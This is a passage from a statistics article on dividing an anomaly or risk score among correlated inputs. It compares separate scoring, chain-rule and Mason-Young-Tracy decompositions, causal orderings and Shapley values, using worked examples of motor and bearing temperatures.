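# Attributing an anomaly or risk score to individual inputs when the inputs are correlated

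## What the score measures and what it means to divide it

Anomaly detection means picking out cases that do not fit a pattern of normal behaviour. Factories use it to catch failing machines, banks to catch fraud, and network operators to catch intruders. A detector takes several measurements of a case, called inputs, combines them into one number, called the score, and raises an alarm when the score passes a threshold. Whoever receives the alarm usually wants to know which inputs produced it. Anomaly attribution is an attempt to answer this question by dividing the score among the inputs.

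Dividing the score is simple if the inputs vary independently, but they seldom do. The temperatures of a pump's motor and the bearing next to it rise and fall together. A hot motor beside a cool bearing is therefore an anomaly even when both readings lie within their usual ranges, because the combination is unusual. Industrial statisticians have known about this problem for decades. In 1995, Mason and Tracy observed that control charts (plots a factory uses to track a process) built on one joint statistic are popular and easy to use but hard to interpret. When such a chart signals, an engineer often has to check the separate chart for each variable to find the one that is out of control.

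### Densities and the two kinds of score

A probability density is a curve, or a surface when there are several inputs, that is high where values are common and low where they are rare. The joint density covers all the inputs at once. The marginal density of an input describes that input alone. The conditional density describes it only among cases where another input has a given value, and it equals the joint density divided by the other input's marginal density. Two inputs are independent when knowing one doesn't change the density of the other, and their joint density is then the product of their marginal densities. Correlation, a number between −1 and 1, measures how closely pairs of values follow a straight line. For jointly Gaussian (bell-shaped) data, zero correlation means the inputs are independent.

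The usual anomaly score is the negative log-density, −ln p(x), where x is the observed case. *On Anomaly Interpretation via Shapley Values* (Takeishi and Kawahara, 2020) lists it among the standard choices, along with reconstruction error, the gap between a case and the copy that a model produces after compressing it. The negative log-density grows as the density shrinks, and the logarithm turns products of densities into sums. Dividing the density by ten always adds about 2.3 to the score.

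An anomaly score needs only a model of normal data, while a risk score also needs a model of bad cases. The risk score is usually the log-likelihood ratio, ln [p(x | bad) / p(x | normal)]. Adding the log of the prior odds that a case is bad gives the log-odds that it is bad given x. Fang and Blum (2026), in *Statistical Analysis of using the Shapley Value for Sensor Anomaly Localization*, apply this ratio to sensors that an attacker may have tampered with. They prove that raising the alarm when the likelihood ratio exceeds the prior odds in favour of normal minimises the probability of error. This proof applies to a verdict on the whole set of readings and does not carry over to deciding which sensor the attacker touched.

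### The squared Mahalanobis distance

For Gaussian data the part of the anomaly score that varies from case to case is the squared Mahalanobis distance, a distance from the mean that allows for variances and correlations. Mayrhofer and Filzmoser (2022), in *Multivariate Outlier Explanations Using Shapley Values and Mahalanobis Distances*, write it as a sum over all pairs of inputs:

D² = Σⱼ Σₖ (xⱼ − μⱼ)(xₖ − μₖ) ωⱼₖ

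Here μⱼ is the mean of input j, and ωⱼₖ is an entry of the precision matrix, the inverse of the table of variances and covariances. For two inputs with mean 0, variance 1 and correlation ρ the sum shortens to

D² = (x₁² − 2ρx₁x₂ + x₂²) / (1 − ρ²)

The full score, for k inputs whose covariance matrix has determinant |C|, is

−ln p(x) = ½D² + ½ ln |C| + (k/2) ln 2π

D² leaves out the last two terms, which are the same for every case and so never change which of two cases looks stranger. With two inputs and a correlation of 0.9, these terms add up to 1.01, and with only one of those inputs they add up to 0.92. If the score included these terms, a method that compares the score of one input with the score of two would therefore attribute part of the change in the constants to the inputs. D² also stays the same when an engineer switches from Celsius to Fahrenheit, whereas the density changes.

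If the mean and covariances are known, D² for non-anomalous Gaussian data follows a chi-square distribution, which is used to set the alarm limits. In LibreTexts' *Table of Chi-square critical values*, the limit that 99% of such data stay under is 9.210 for two inputs and 6.635 for one. A single reading therefore exceeds its limit when it lies more than 2.58 standard deviations from its mean. Mayrhofer and Filzmoser describe the lower 97.5% limit as a common convention. They add that in practice one has to estimate the mean and covariances by methods that outliers cannot distort, since anomalies would otherwise skew the score used to detect them.

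### Two examples, and the part that belongs to neither input

When the correlation is zero, D² is x₁² + x₂², so each input contributes its own square and dividing the score requires no theory of attribution. Fang and Blum show that the log-likelihood ratio also splits into one term per input, provided that the inputs are independent among the bad cases as well as among the normal ones.

Correlation adds a third term:

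D² = x₁² + x₂² + J, where J = [ρ²(x₁² + x₂²) − 2ρx₁x₂] / (1 − ρ²)

J involves both readings, and its sign depends on whether they are consistent with each other. In the next two examples, the first input is motor temperature and the second is bearing temperature. Both are standardized to mean 0 and variance 1, and their correlation is 0.9.

Example A is the case (2, 0), a fairly warm motor beside a bearing at exactly its average. Neither reading is extreme alone. About one normal motor reading in 22 is at least as far from the mean as 2. But among normal cases with the motor at 2, the bearing readings centre on 1.8 with a standard deviation of 0.44, so a reading of 0 is about four standard deviations too low. The score is 4/0.19 = 21.05, far above the limit of 9.21, and only about one normal pair in 37,000 would score higher.

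Example B is the case (4, 3.6). Both readings are far outside their own limits, but they agree perfectly, since 3.6 is the bearing's average reading when the motor reads 4. The score is 16, which is also well past the limit but lower than the score of Example A, even though both readings are much further from their means.

A plain sum of squares would give 4 for Example A and 28.96 for Example B, missing the first and overstating the second. The joint part makes up the difference, adding 17.05 in Example A and subtracting 12.96 in Example B. *Moment-Based Anomaly Detection in High-Dimensional Mixed Data* (2026) describes both errors in general terms. Correlated inputs can repeat one underlying departure, so that a sum counts it several times, and a set of moderate deviations can be much more unusual together than any of them is alone. The textbook chapter *Multivariate Control Charts* similarly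 compares an elliptical limit on two variables jointly with independent limits on each, for factory processes.

J depends on how the score is split, so an attribution cannot report two private shares and one common share as fixed quantities. The sum over pairs in the precision matrix splits the same scores differently. For Example A, the motor's own term is 4 × 5.26 = 21.05 and the mixed terms vanish because the bearing reading is 0, so this split has no joint part. For Example B, the motor's own term is 84.2, the bearing's is 68.2, and the mixed terms come to −136.4, which leaves 16. Mayrhofer and Filzmoser warn against reading this sum as a set of contributions from single variables, and the size of the numbers in Example B suggests why. An input's own part depends on whether the other input is ignored or held fixed.

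Many methods require the inputs' shares to add up to the whole score, but this does little to determine what the shares should be. In Example A, (21.05, 0), (0, 21.05) and an even split all meet the requirement, so choosing between them takes another criterion.

The same two cases show why an anomaly score and a risk score can differ even before either is divided among the inputs. Suppose the bad cases are those in which the motor sensor reads 2 units too high and everything else stays normal. The log-likelihood ratio for Example A is then +10.5, which is strong evidence of that fault. For Example B it is −2.5. Its readings are very unusual, but they are about twelve times more probable under the normal model than under this fault. Attributing the anomaly score in Example B therefore explains why the case is rare, but may have no bearing on whether it is bad in the way the reviewer fears.

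### Three questions an attribution may answer

Reviewers who ask "which input did it?" may mean any of three things. The first, *the response question*, is which inputs the score function reacts to and how strongly. It concerns the formula or program that computes the score. In Example A the score falls by about 2.1 if the motor reading drops by 0.1, and by about 1.8 if the bearing reading rises by 0.1. The function responds almost equally to both inputs, even though the bearing reading is exactly average. In *Feature relevance quantification in explainable AI*, Janzing, Minorics and Blöbaum (2019) insist on separating this question from any question about the world. An algorithm's inputs cause its output, and we can study that relation without knowing how the features affect one another outside the computer.

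*The fault question* asks which input was wrong. It is about the pump, and it has a true answer even when nobody can find it. Example A fits two explanations. The motor sensor may have jumped to 2 while the motor was really near its average, or the bearing sensor may have stuck at 0 while the motor really was at 2. Either would be an isolated fault, which alters one input and leaves the other unchanged. Example B looks more like a spreading fault, in which the motor overheats and warms the bearing, but a hot pump room could also warm both, and then neither part is faulty. In each example, the competing explanations produce the same readings, and so the same score. Takeishi and Kawahara therefore hold that rigorously localizing an anomaly requires a physical or causal model of the system, and they treat attribution as a looser problem that yields partial clues.

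Fang and Blum make the fault question testable by specifying the normal distribution and an attack that affects only the first of two sensors. They then measure how often a test wrongly decides whether that sensor's reading is anomalous, so a method's answer can be checked. When the correlation is strong, the popular methods do better or worse than a simple check of the single reading, depending on the correlation's sign.

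*The repair question* is what change to the inputs would bring the score back to normal. Idé, Dhurandhar and colleagues (2021) study it in *Anomaly Attribution with Likelihood Compensation*, for a model that predicts a building's energy use from many sensors. When actual use is far from the prediction, their method searches for a correction to the sensor values that would make the observed use probable, with penalties that favour small corrections to few sensors. They interpret the correction as a suggested action, which is its appeal, but it need not identify the cause. In Example A, either lowering the motor reading to 0 or raising the bearing reading to 1.8 would bring the score under the limit, so a repair crew could act on one when the fault was in the other.

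*Black-Box Anomaly Attribution* (2023) calls several widely used methods "deviation-agnostic" because they explain the prediction without accounting for how far the actual outcome deviated from it. These methods include Shapley values, which average an input's added contribution over all orders of bringing the inputs in. The criticism seems right when a method is applied to a prediction, but it has less force when the method divides the anomaly score itself, which already measures a deviation.

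An attribution method misleads when readers take its answer to one of these questions as an answer to another. Janzing and colleagues give a simple example. Take a function that returns its first input and ignores its second, and let the two inputs always be equal. A Shapley value that fills in unknown inputs from their correlation with the known ones gives the ignored input half of the credit. That is defensible as an account of what the second input reveals about the output, but it is false as an answer to the response question because the function never uses the second input.

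*True to the Model or True to the Data?* (Chen, Janizek and colleagues, 2020) concludes from two experiments that neither treatment of correlation is correct in general. In the first, a model predicts which applicants will default on a loan, and each applicant may reset up to ten features to the average, in the order that an attribution ranks them. Attributions that break the correlations between inputs lowered the predicted risk much faster than attributions that keep them. In the second, 40 of 1,000 genes determine a simulated response to a drug, and attributions that keep the correlations recovered more of the 40. The loan result was almost certain, since changing a feature that the model does not use cannot change its output. The gene result calls for more caution. Spreading credit over correlated genes helps a biologist who plans to test a long shortlist, but it may not suit an engineer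 who has time to open only one machine and needs the input responsible ranked first. By contrast, *Conditional Attribution for Root Cause Analysis in Time-Series Anomaly Detection* (2026) warns that methods that ignore the dependence between sensors do not reliably identify root causes in sensor data.

In their survey *Local Additive Feature Attribution*, Sarpong and Commey (2026) report a comparison of six attribution methods on four tasks, in which the median rank correlation between two explanations of the same prediction was below 0.5. They argue that every attribution method relies on assumptions, and that asking which of two conflicting explanations is correct is usually ill-posed. This is fair for the response and repair questions, because their answers depend on which changes to the inputs one allows. But the fault question has a correct answer, because whether one of the pump's sensors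 failed is a matter of fact. A division of the score that attributes the fault to the wrong sensor is therefore an error, even if it follows from its assumptions.

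## Scoring inputs alone and one after another

The simplest division gives each input the score it would get if nobody had measured the others. To see what this leaves out, multiply and divide the joint density by the two marginal densities:

p(x₁, x₂) = p₁(x₁) × p₂(x₂) × c, where c = p(x₁, x₂) / [p₁(x₁) p₂(x₂)]

In logarithms this becomes

ln p(x₁, x₂) = ln p₁(x₁) + ln p₂(x₂) + ln c

The copula density, c, is the ratio of how common a pair of readings is to how common it would be if the inputs were independent. With more than two inputs, each has its own marginal term, but a single c still covers all the dependence among them. A detector that adds up marginal scores treats c as 1 for every case, so ln c is always 0.

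For the pump with a correlation of 0.9, c is often far from 1. The readings in Example A, 2 for the motor and 0 for the bearing, are about 2,200 times rarer together than they would be if the inputs were independent. The readings in Example B, 4 and 3.6, are about 1,500 times more common. On the scale of D², scoring the inputs alone omits the joint part J, because −2 ln c equals J plus a constant. The score is then the plain sum of squares, which splits into 4 and 0 in Example A and into 16 and 12.96 in Example B.

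J averages zero over normal cases, so the sum of the separate scores is right on average, and checking typical output would not reveal the mistake. But at this correlation the sum, x₁² + x₂², exceeds the limit of 9.21 in about 2.9% of normal cases instead of 1%. Nearly all of these false alarms come from pumps with both parts warm or both cool. The sum also raises no alarm for cases like Example A.

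*Multivariate Control Charts* gives a real example of this, with 20 groups of four measurements on two quality characteristics whose correlation within groups is 0.92. A joint chart puts groups 10 and 20 outside the limit. Separate charts for the two characteristics flag no groups, because groups 10 and 20 are unusual only in how the two values combine.

Adjusting the separate limits doesn't solve this. *Multivariate Statistical Process Control Charts* (Bersimis, Psarakis and Panaretos, 2006) reviews two adjustments. The Bonferroni method divides the permitted false alarm rate by the number of charts, so with two inputs and a rate of 1%, each reading may be up to 2.81 standard deviations from its mean. Hayter and Tsui's method raises an alarm when the largest standardized deviation passes a critical value that depends on the correlations. Both methods control how often normal cases raise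 an alarm. But the largest deviation in Example A is 2, and the correlation affects at most the limit, not the deviation compared with it.

One advantage of separate scores is that each input's term depends only on its own reading, so an isolated fault in another input can't change it. In Example A, the scores (4, 0) attribute the whole anomaly to the motor sensor. That is correct if the motor sensor jumped to 2 by itself, but wrong if the motor really was at 2 and the bearing sensor was stuck at 0.

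### Double counting

The naive Bayes classifier relies on the same assumption. It adds up one log-likelihood ratio per input, as if the inputs were independent among the bad cases and among the normal ones. Rennie, Shih and colleagues write in *Tackling the Poor Assumptions of Naive Bayes Text Classifiers* that its severe assumptions make it fast and easy to use but worsen its results on text.

Suppose that in a company's email the words "gift" and "card" always appear together, in 20% of fraudulent messages and 1% of legitimate ones. Seeing both words should multiply the odds of fraud by 20. Naive Bayes multiplies the odds by 20 for "gift" and by 20 again for "card", a total factor of 400. If one message in 100 is fraudulent, the correct probability of fraud for a message containing both words is 17%, but naive Bayes gives 80%.

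The naive Bayes score is easy to divide among the words because it is already a sum, with 3.0 for each word and 6.0 in total. These shares are exact, but the total is inflated because the phrase should score only 3.0. No method of dividing the total can correct it.

The inflation grows with the number of redundant inputs. If ten thermometers in one room have pairwise correlations of 0.9 and all read 2 standard deviations high, their separate scores add up to 40, far above the limit of 23.21 for ten independent inputs. D² is only 4.40, because ten such highly correlated readings carry little more information than one.

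Some anomaly detectors score each reading by its tail probability instead of its density. The tail probability is the chance that a normal reading would lie at least as far out, and the detector adds up the negative logarithms of these probabilities. This puts temperature and vibration on the same scale, whatever the shapes of their distributions, but adding the scores still assumes that the readings are independent. Fisher's method, a standard way of combining tests, doubles the sum, and its 99% limit for two inputs is 13.28. Example A scores 6.18, so it is classed as normal. Example B scores 35.4, which would have a chance of about 1 in 2.7 million if the readings were independent. Its squared Mahalanobis distance of 16 corresponds to about 1 in 3,000.

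People accept these errors partly because fitting a joint model takes a lot of data. With 20 inputs, it requires estimating 190 correlations as well as 20 means and 20 variances, and estimates from a small sample are poor.

### The chain rule

To keep the dependence, a method has to score some inputs in the light of others. Rearranging the definition of a conditional density gives p(x₁, x₂) = p(x₁) p(x₂ | x₁). Repeating the step for further inputs and taking negative logarithms gives the chain-rule decomposition:

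−ln p(x) = −ln p(x₁) − ln p(x₂ | x₁) − … − ln p(xₖ | x₁, …, xₖ₋₁)

This holds for any density, Gaussian or not, and the terms always add up to the whole score. In the Gaussian case with two standardized inputs, the bearing readings that go with a motor reading of x₁ have mean ρx₁ and variance 1 − ρ². The decomposition of D² is then

D² = x₁² + (x₂ − ρx₁)² / (1 − ρ²)

In Example A, scoring the motor first gives 2² = 4 for the motor and 1.8² / 0.19 = 17.05 for the bearing. Scoring the bearing first gives 0 for the bearing and 2² / 0.19 = 21.05 for the motor. The bearing's share of the score is therefore 81% in the first order and zero in the second. In Example B, scoring the motor first gives 16 for the motor and 0 for the bearing, because the bearing's value is exactly the one predicted from the motor's. Scoring the bearing first gives 12.96 for the bearing and 3.04 for the motor.

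The input that comes first gets its marginal term, and the input that comes last gets its marginal term plus all of J, so reversing the order moves J from one input to the other. In Example A, J is 17.05, so coming last raises an input's score by that amount. In Example B, J is −12.96, so coming last lowers it. The chain rule therefore includes the term that separate scoring leaves out, but assigns it to one input based only on position.

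A method by Hawkins, which Bersimis and colleagues also review, removes the order by predicting each input from all the others. Every input then comes last. The results for the pump, with the motor's share listed first, are:

| Method | Example A | Total | Example B | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Each input alone | (4, 0) | 4 | (16, 12.96) | 28.96 |
| Chain rule, motor first | (4, 17.05) | 21.05 | (16, 0) | 16 |
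| Chain rule, bearing first | (21.05, 0) | 21.05 | (3.04, 12.96) | 16 |
| Each input given the other | (21.05, 17.05) | 38.10 | (3.04, 0) | 3.04 |

Hawkins's terms are useful for testing, but they don't add up to the score. They count J twice, which nearly doubles the total in Example A and shrinks it to 3.04 in Example B, a case well past the alarm limit.

### The Cholesky form

For many Gaussian inputs, software can get all the chain-rule terms at once from a Cholesky factorisation. This writes the covariance matrix as C = LLᵀ, where L is a matrix with zeros above its diagonal and Lᵀ is L with rows and columns swapped. Solving Lz = x − μ from the top row down gives a list of numbers z whose squares add up to the score:

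D² = (x − μ)ᵀ C⁻¹ (x − μ) = zᵀz = z₁² + z₂² + … + zₖ²

Row j of L involves only the first j inputs, so zⱼ is the part of input j that the earlier inputs don't predict, divided by the standard deviation that remains once they are known. For the pump with the motor first, the rows of L are (1, 0) and (0.9, 0.436), which give z₁ = x₁ and z₂ = (x₂ − 0.9x₁) / 0.436. Example A becomes (2, −4.13), whose squares are 4 and 17.05. The minus sign is worth keeping for the reviewer because it means the bearing is too cool for the motor's reading.

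The constant in the full negative log-density, 1.01, divides in the same way. With the motor first, 0.92 belongs to the motor and 0.09 to the bearing. Reversing the order swaps these amounts too.

The factorisation takes the inputs in the order of the columns in the data file, so reordering the columns can change the attribution even though the data stay the same. If someone sorts the columns alphabetically, "bearing" comes before "motor" and the whole score of Example A moves to the motor.

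Another way to get independent terms is to use principal components, which are uncorrelated combinations of the inputs. For the pump, they are the sum and the difference of the two readings, each divided by √2, with variances 1.9 and 0.1. In Example A, the sum contributes 1.05 to D² and the difference contributes 20. In Example B, the sum contributes 15.2 and the difference 0.8. These contributions don't depend on the order of the inputs, and they are easy to understand. The first pump's two readings are unusually far apart, and the second pump is hot all over.

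However, these are shares of combinations, and the reviewer asked about inputs. Bersimis and colleagues note that components don't always have a physical interpretation. *High Dimensional Process Monitoring Using Robust Sparse Probabilistic Principal Component Analysis* (2019) has this difficulty with components inferred from the data. Finding the component that moved is simple, assuming only one moves at a time, but finding the measured variables behind it is harder. Forcina, Lepore and Paynabar (2026), in *Statistical Process Monitoring of Functional Linear Models*, also reduce their estimates to components before monitoring them, and they need a separate procedure after each alarm to identify which part of the model changed.

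### The Mason-Young-Tracy decomposition

Engineers seldom know the true mean and covariances of a process, so they estimate them from a sample of normal operation. D² computed with these estimates is called Hotelling's T², after Harold Hotelling, who applied it to bombsights in a 1947 paper. Its alarm limit is higher than the chi-square limit to allow for errors in the estimates, and the difference shrinks as the sample grows.

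In the 1995 paper that introduced the method, Mason and Tracy and their co-author John Young proposed splitting T² into independent parts so that engineers could see which variable contributed to an alarm. The parts are the chain-rule terms. For three inputs in their listed order,

T² = T²(1) + T²(2 | 1) + T²(3 | 1, 2)

*Identification of the out-of-control variable based on Hotelling's T2 statistic* (Lee, 2018) derives each term from a regression. T²(3 | 1, 2) is the squared difference between the actual reading of input 3 and its prediction from inputs 1 and 2, divided by the variance that the regression leaves unexplained. A quicker way to get the same value is to subtract T² for inputs 1 and 2 from T² for inputs 1, 2 and 3.

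The p inputs can be ordered in p! = 1 × 2 × … × p ways. An input's term depends on which inputs came before it, but not on their order. Each input therefore has one term for every subset of the other p − 1 inputs, which gives p × 2ᵖ⁻¹ distinct terms in all.

| Inputs | Orders | Distinct terms |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 6 | 12 |
| 4 | 24 | 32 |
| 5 | 120 | 80 |
| 10 | 3,628,800 | 5,120 |
| 20 | 2.4 × 10¹⁸ | 10,485,760 |

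Agog, Dikko and Asiribo list all 24 orders for four inputs in *Determining out-of-control variable(s) in a multivariate quality control chart*, but doing this by hand for many more inputs is impractical. Since every term is a difference between two T² values, a computer needs to calculate only one T² for each non-empty subset of inputs. That is 31 values for five inputs and over a million for twenty.

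Lee applies the method to water quality. The model comes from 30 normal samples, and a later sample raises an alarm with a T² of 26.11. None of its five measurements is unusual alone, and their separate scores add up to only about 5. Two of the 120 orders divide the 26.11 as follows:

| Measurement | Order: pH, phosphate, nitrate, oxygen, residue | Order: oxygen, phosphate, pH, residue, nitrate |
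|---|---|---|
| pH | 0.96 | 12.63 |
| Phosphate | 9.32 | 0.14 |
| Nitrate | 0.33 | 0.11 |
| Dissolved oxygen | 5.55 | 2.04 |
| Residue after evaporation | 9.95 | 11.20 |

The pH goes from almost no share of the score to the largest, and phosphate does the reverse. Their relationship explains much of this. In the normal samples pH and phosphate rise and fall together, with a correlation of 0.77. In this sample the pH is about one standard deviation below its mean while the phosphate is more than one above, so whichever comes later in the order looks strange given the other.

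### How engineers read the terms

Every term has its own control limit. In the water example, the 1% limits rise from 7.85 for a measurement alone to 9.31 for one given the other four, because each additional predictor uses up some of the information in the 30 samples. An unconditional term above its limit means that the input is outside its own normal range, while a conditional term above its limit means that the input no longer has its usual relationship with the inputs before it. *Fault detection and isolation of faults in a multivariate process* (Verron, Li and Tiplica, 2010) describes how engineers check all the unconditional terms first, then all the terms with one predictor, then those with two, until they find a term that accounts for the alarm.

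Mason and colleagues (1997), in *A Practical Approach for Interpreting Multivariate T-2 Control Chart Signals*, recommended steps that make this search faster. As Lee presents them, the engineer removes every input whose own term exceeds its limit and recomputes T² for the rest. If the rest still raise an alarm, the engineer computes the terms with one predictor, removes the pairs that exceed their limits and checks again. In the water example, no single measurement exceeds its limit, but phosphate given pH and pH given phosphate both exceed theirs. The other three measurements together raise no alarm, so the engineer stops after 25 terms instead of 80 and identifies the relationship between pH and phosphate as the cause.

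Because it computes fewer terms, the search never reaches the residue's term, which is above its limit in both orders of the table. A method that Murphy proposed in 1987 gives yet another answer for the same sample. It starts with the input that has the largest term of its own, keeps adding the input that leaves the smallest part of T² unexplained, and stops when the remainder is within its limit. Here it selects oxygen, pH, phosphate and residue, and leaves out only nitrate. The search selects two inputs and Murphy's method selects four, although both are reasonable procedures built from the same T² values.

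The 1997 steps also give different results on the two pumps. In Example A neither temperature exceeds its own limit but both conditional terms do, so the engineer learns that the usual relationship between the motor and bearing temperatures no longer holds. This is a good answer because the readings can't show which sensor is wrong. In Example B both temperatures exceed their limits, so the engineer removes both at the first step and blames both. The search ends before anyone computes the conditional terms, 0 and 3.04, which would have shown that the two temperatures agree. Because the first step scores each input alone, it repeats the double counting.

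Lee also tests these methods in a simulation with three equally correlated inputs, where an isolated fault shifts the mean of the first input and leaves the other two unchanged. With a correlation of 0.8 and a shift of three standard deviations, at least one of the first input's four terms exceeds its limit 99.8% of the time. The input's own term exceeds its limit 85.7% of the time, and Murphy's method identifies the input only 0.8% of the time. With a correlation of 0.2, the three rates are much closer, at 73.9%, 72.8% and 64.9%.

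Murphy's method fails because the first input's own term accounts for only about 9 of a T² of about 31, so the method keeps adding inputs that are not at fault. But the 99.8% figure overstates performance, since Lee's count ignores inputs that are wrongly blamed. In the same setting, the shift leaves the second input four standard deviations from the value predicted from the first. The second input's term given the first would exceed a 1% limit about 92% of the time. The same goes for the third input. An engineer who examines every term would catch the faulty input almost every time but would usually suspect the other two as well. Lee also points out that engineers look at the terms only after T² has raised an alarm, and large terms are more common in those cases than the limits assume.

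Bersimis and colleagues nevertheless call the decomposition the most promising way to interpret an alarm. Its main drawback, in their view, is that there are p! possible partitions, which are not independent of one another. The terms within one order are independent for normal data, but an engineer who compares several orders is using the same evidence more than once. Bersimis, Panaretos and Psarakis (2009), in *Multivariate Statistical Process Control Charts and the Problem of Interpretation*, add that four earlier and later methods, including Murphy's, are special cases of the decomposition. The 2019 paper on sparse components still describes it as the most common method.

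Li, Jin and Shi (2008) are more critical, finding that the decomposition takes a lot of computation and has a limited ability to diagnose root causes when there are many variables. Much faster computers have since weakened the first objection for a dozen inputs or so. The second is harder to answer, because computing more terms doesn't help an engineer who has no reason to prefer one order to another.

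### When an order is justified

Sometimes the inputs have a natural order in time. Bersimis and colleagues describe Wade and Woodall's chart for a process with two steps, in which the quality of the first step affects the quality of the second. The chart monitors the first step directly. For the second step, it monitors the difference between the actual quality and the quality predicted from the first step. Each term therefore shows whether its step added anything unusual to what it received, and a bad result that the second step merely inherited counts only against the first. Language models also score tokens in order, assigning each one a probability given the text before it.

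Known causes can also settle the order. Li, Jin and Shi combine the decomposition with a causal graph, a diagram whose arrows run from causes to their effects. Verron and colleagues explain their result. An order is less accurate for diagnosis if it predicts any variable from its own effects, direct or indirect. All the other orders lead to the same decomposition, in which each variable's term is conditional only on its direct causes. Suppose that the motor warms both the bearing and the oil, which don't otherwise affect each other. Four of the six orders then put an effect before its cause. The two that start with the motor both come down to

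T² = T²(motor) + T²(bearing | motor) + T²(oil | motor)

Scoring the inputs one after another in a single order takes only p terms instead of p × 2ᵖ⁻¹. Example B shows why the order matters. If the motor overheated and warmed the bearing, scoring the motor first correctly gives it 16 and the bearing 0. Scoring the bearing first gives the bearing 12.96 for heat that came from the motor. The motor then gets only 3.04, the score for the part of its heat that the bearing's reading doesn't predict.

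Verron and colleagues test the causal version on a simulated metal-forming process with five variables. Temperature affects how easily the metal flows. Temperature and the force that holds the sheet both affect the tension in the workpiece, and flow and tension determine its final size. The simulation shifts every possible combination of the five variables by three standard deviations, which gives 31 fault scenarios with 5,000 cases each. The method correctly diagnoses 87% to 96% of the detected cases when one variable is at fault, but only 35% when all five are.

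In one scenario, the temperature and the holding force both shift, and separate charts make all five variables look faulty. The causal method singles out the two real causes in a plot of 50 cases from this scenario, but it is right in only 46% of all the detected cases. Although the comparison with separate charts is encouraging, it doesn't show that an engineer could rely on the method when there are several faults.

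A causal order suits the faults in this test because they spread along the arrows, as the separate charts show. Isolated faults don't spread this way. Suppose the motor in Example A is at its average temperature but its sensor has jumped to 2. The motor still comes before the bearing in the causal graph, so the causal order gives the motor 4 and the healthy bearing 17.05. But the graph describes how temperatures affect one another, and a false reading doesn't change the bearing's temperature. Knowing the causes therefore justifies an order only if the fault itself spreads from cause to effect.

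Ordering the inputs by time has the same limitation. If the system reads the motor sensor a second before the bearing sensor, it is reasonable to predict the bearing reading from the motor reading, the only one available at that point. A false motor reading then makes a normal bearing reading look surprising. The time order determines which information was available for each prediction, but the most surprising reading isn't necessarily the faulty one.

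Paredes, Yang and Reis likewise argue that standard multivariate monitoring has difficulty with localized faults because it lacks causal modelling. But few detectors come with a reliable causal graph. Wierda and Timm, whose work Bersimis and colleagues review, assume that an engineer can rank the variables in advance. Wierda's method puts the variables most sensitive to shifts first. An engineer may have good judgment about a familiar machine, but ranking its variables means deciding beforehand which inputs to score alone and which to give a low score if the earlier ones predict them.

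When inputs share an unmeasured cause, such as a hot pump room that warms both the motor and the bearing, there is no reason to score either input first. Following the column order of a table then makes the attribution arbitrary, even though its terms add up exactly to the total score. One option is to average each input's term over all possible orders, as Shapley values do.

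## Shapley values from the density of each subset

Averaging over every possible order comes from game theory. In 1953, Lloyd Shapley showed how to divide a payout among players who had earned it together. The players join the game one at a time, and each receives the amount they add to the total. A player's Shapley value is the average of that amount over all the orders in which the players could join. For a detector, the inputs are the players and the score is the payout.

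With p inputs, the share of input j is

φⱼ = Σ [|S|! (p − |S| − 1)! / p!] × [v(S ∪ {j}) − v(S)]

The sum runs over every subset S of the other inputs, including the empty one, and |S| is the number of inputs in S. The value function v(S) is the score when only the inputs in S are known. The fraction is the proportion of the p! orders in which exactly the inputs in S come before j. With three inputs, it is 1/3 when S is empty, 1/6 for each of the two subsets with one input, and 1/3 when S contains both other inputs. The 2019 paper *Do Not Trust Additive Explanations* proves that this weighted sum equals the plain average over all orders.

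### What the axioms settle

Shapley proved that only this formula satisfies four axioms, which *A Comparative Study of Methods for Estimating Conditional Shapley Values* (2023) lists as follows:

- Efficiency: the shares add up to the score with all inputs known minus the score with none known.
- Symmetry: two inputs that add the same amount to every subset get equal shares.
- Dummy: an input that adds nothing to any subset gets zero.
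- Linearity: if a score is a weighted sum of other scores, its shares are the same weighted sum of their shares.

These axioms rule out the chain rule's dependence on column order. According to *Axiomatic characterization of pointwise Shapley decompositions* (2023), they also give a foundation to averaging over orders, which would otherwise be only a heuristic. People often treat them as proof that the division is fair, but a fair division of a payout need not identify a fault. Suppose the pump's motor reads 2 and its bearing reads −2. With a correlation of 0.9, D² is 80, and symmetry gives each input 40. If one sensor failed and the other is fine, half of the score goes to a healthy sensor.

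The axioms also don't determine the value function. A detector normally needs all its inputs, so someone has to define its score when some are missing. Takeishi and Kawahara call this a hard problem with no unique solution. Many methods fill in the missing inputs with substitute values. A density model can score the known inputs by themselves, which is more direct.

### The score of a subset

Subset-density Shapley uses the negative log of the joint density of the known inputs:

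v(S) = −ln p(x_S)

Here x_S is the list of readings in S, and v is 0 for the empty subset. Adding input j to S then changes the score by

v(S ∪ {j}) − v(S) = −ln p(xⱼ | x_S)

This is the term that the chain rule assigns to j when the inputs in S come first. The Shapley value of j is therefore its chain-rule term averaged over all orders of the inputs. For Gaussian data, it is a weighted average of the Mason-Young-Tracy terms for j, so an engineer who has computed all of those terms only needs to take that average.

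On the scale of D², v(S) is the squared Mahalanobis distance of the known readings, calculated from their own means and covariances. The pump has four subsets:

| Known inputs | Example A (2, 0) | Example B (4, 3.6) |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 0 |
| Motor only | 4 | 16 |
| Bearing only | 0 | 12.96 |
| Both | 21.05 | 16 |

In Example A, the motor adds 4 if it comes first and 21.05 if it comes second, so its share is the average, 12.53. The bearing adds 0 or 17.05, so its share is 8.53. In Example B, the motor adds 16 or 3.04 and the bearing adds 12.96 or 0, so their shares are 9.52 and 6.48.

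With two inputs, the general result is

φ₁ = x₁² + J/2 and φ₂ = x₂² + J/2

Each input gets its separate score plus an equal share of the joint part J. This corrects the double counting in the separate scores. The ten thermometers that all read 2 standard deviations high get 0.44 each instead of 4, and these shares add up to the correct D² of 4.40. If v is the true log-likelihood ratio, the words "gift" and "card" get 1.5 each, which add up to the correct score of 3.0 for the phrase.

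Both shares include J/2, so they differ by x₁² − x₂², just as the separate scores do. With two standardized inputs, the Shapley value therefore always ranks them in the same order as scoring each one alone. This ranking can be misleading in Example A. If the bearing sensor is stuck at 0 while the motor really is at 2, the healthy motor still ranks above the faulty sensor.

The Shapley values also don't match the division that any single explanation would call for in either example. In Example A, all 21.05 should go to whichever sensor failed. In Example B, all 16 should go to the motor if it overheated and warmed the bearing. The Shapley value gives the motor about 60% in both examples. This split is a compromise between explanations, only one of which can be true, so a reviewer who reads 60/40 as "mostly the motor, partly the bearing" has misunderstood it.

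### The cost of 2ᵖ subsets

The exact formula needs a density for each of the 2ᵖ subsets, which is about a billion densities for thirty inputs.

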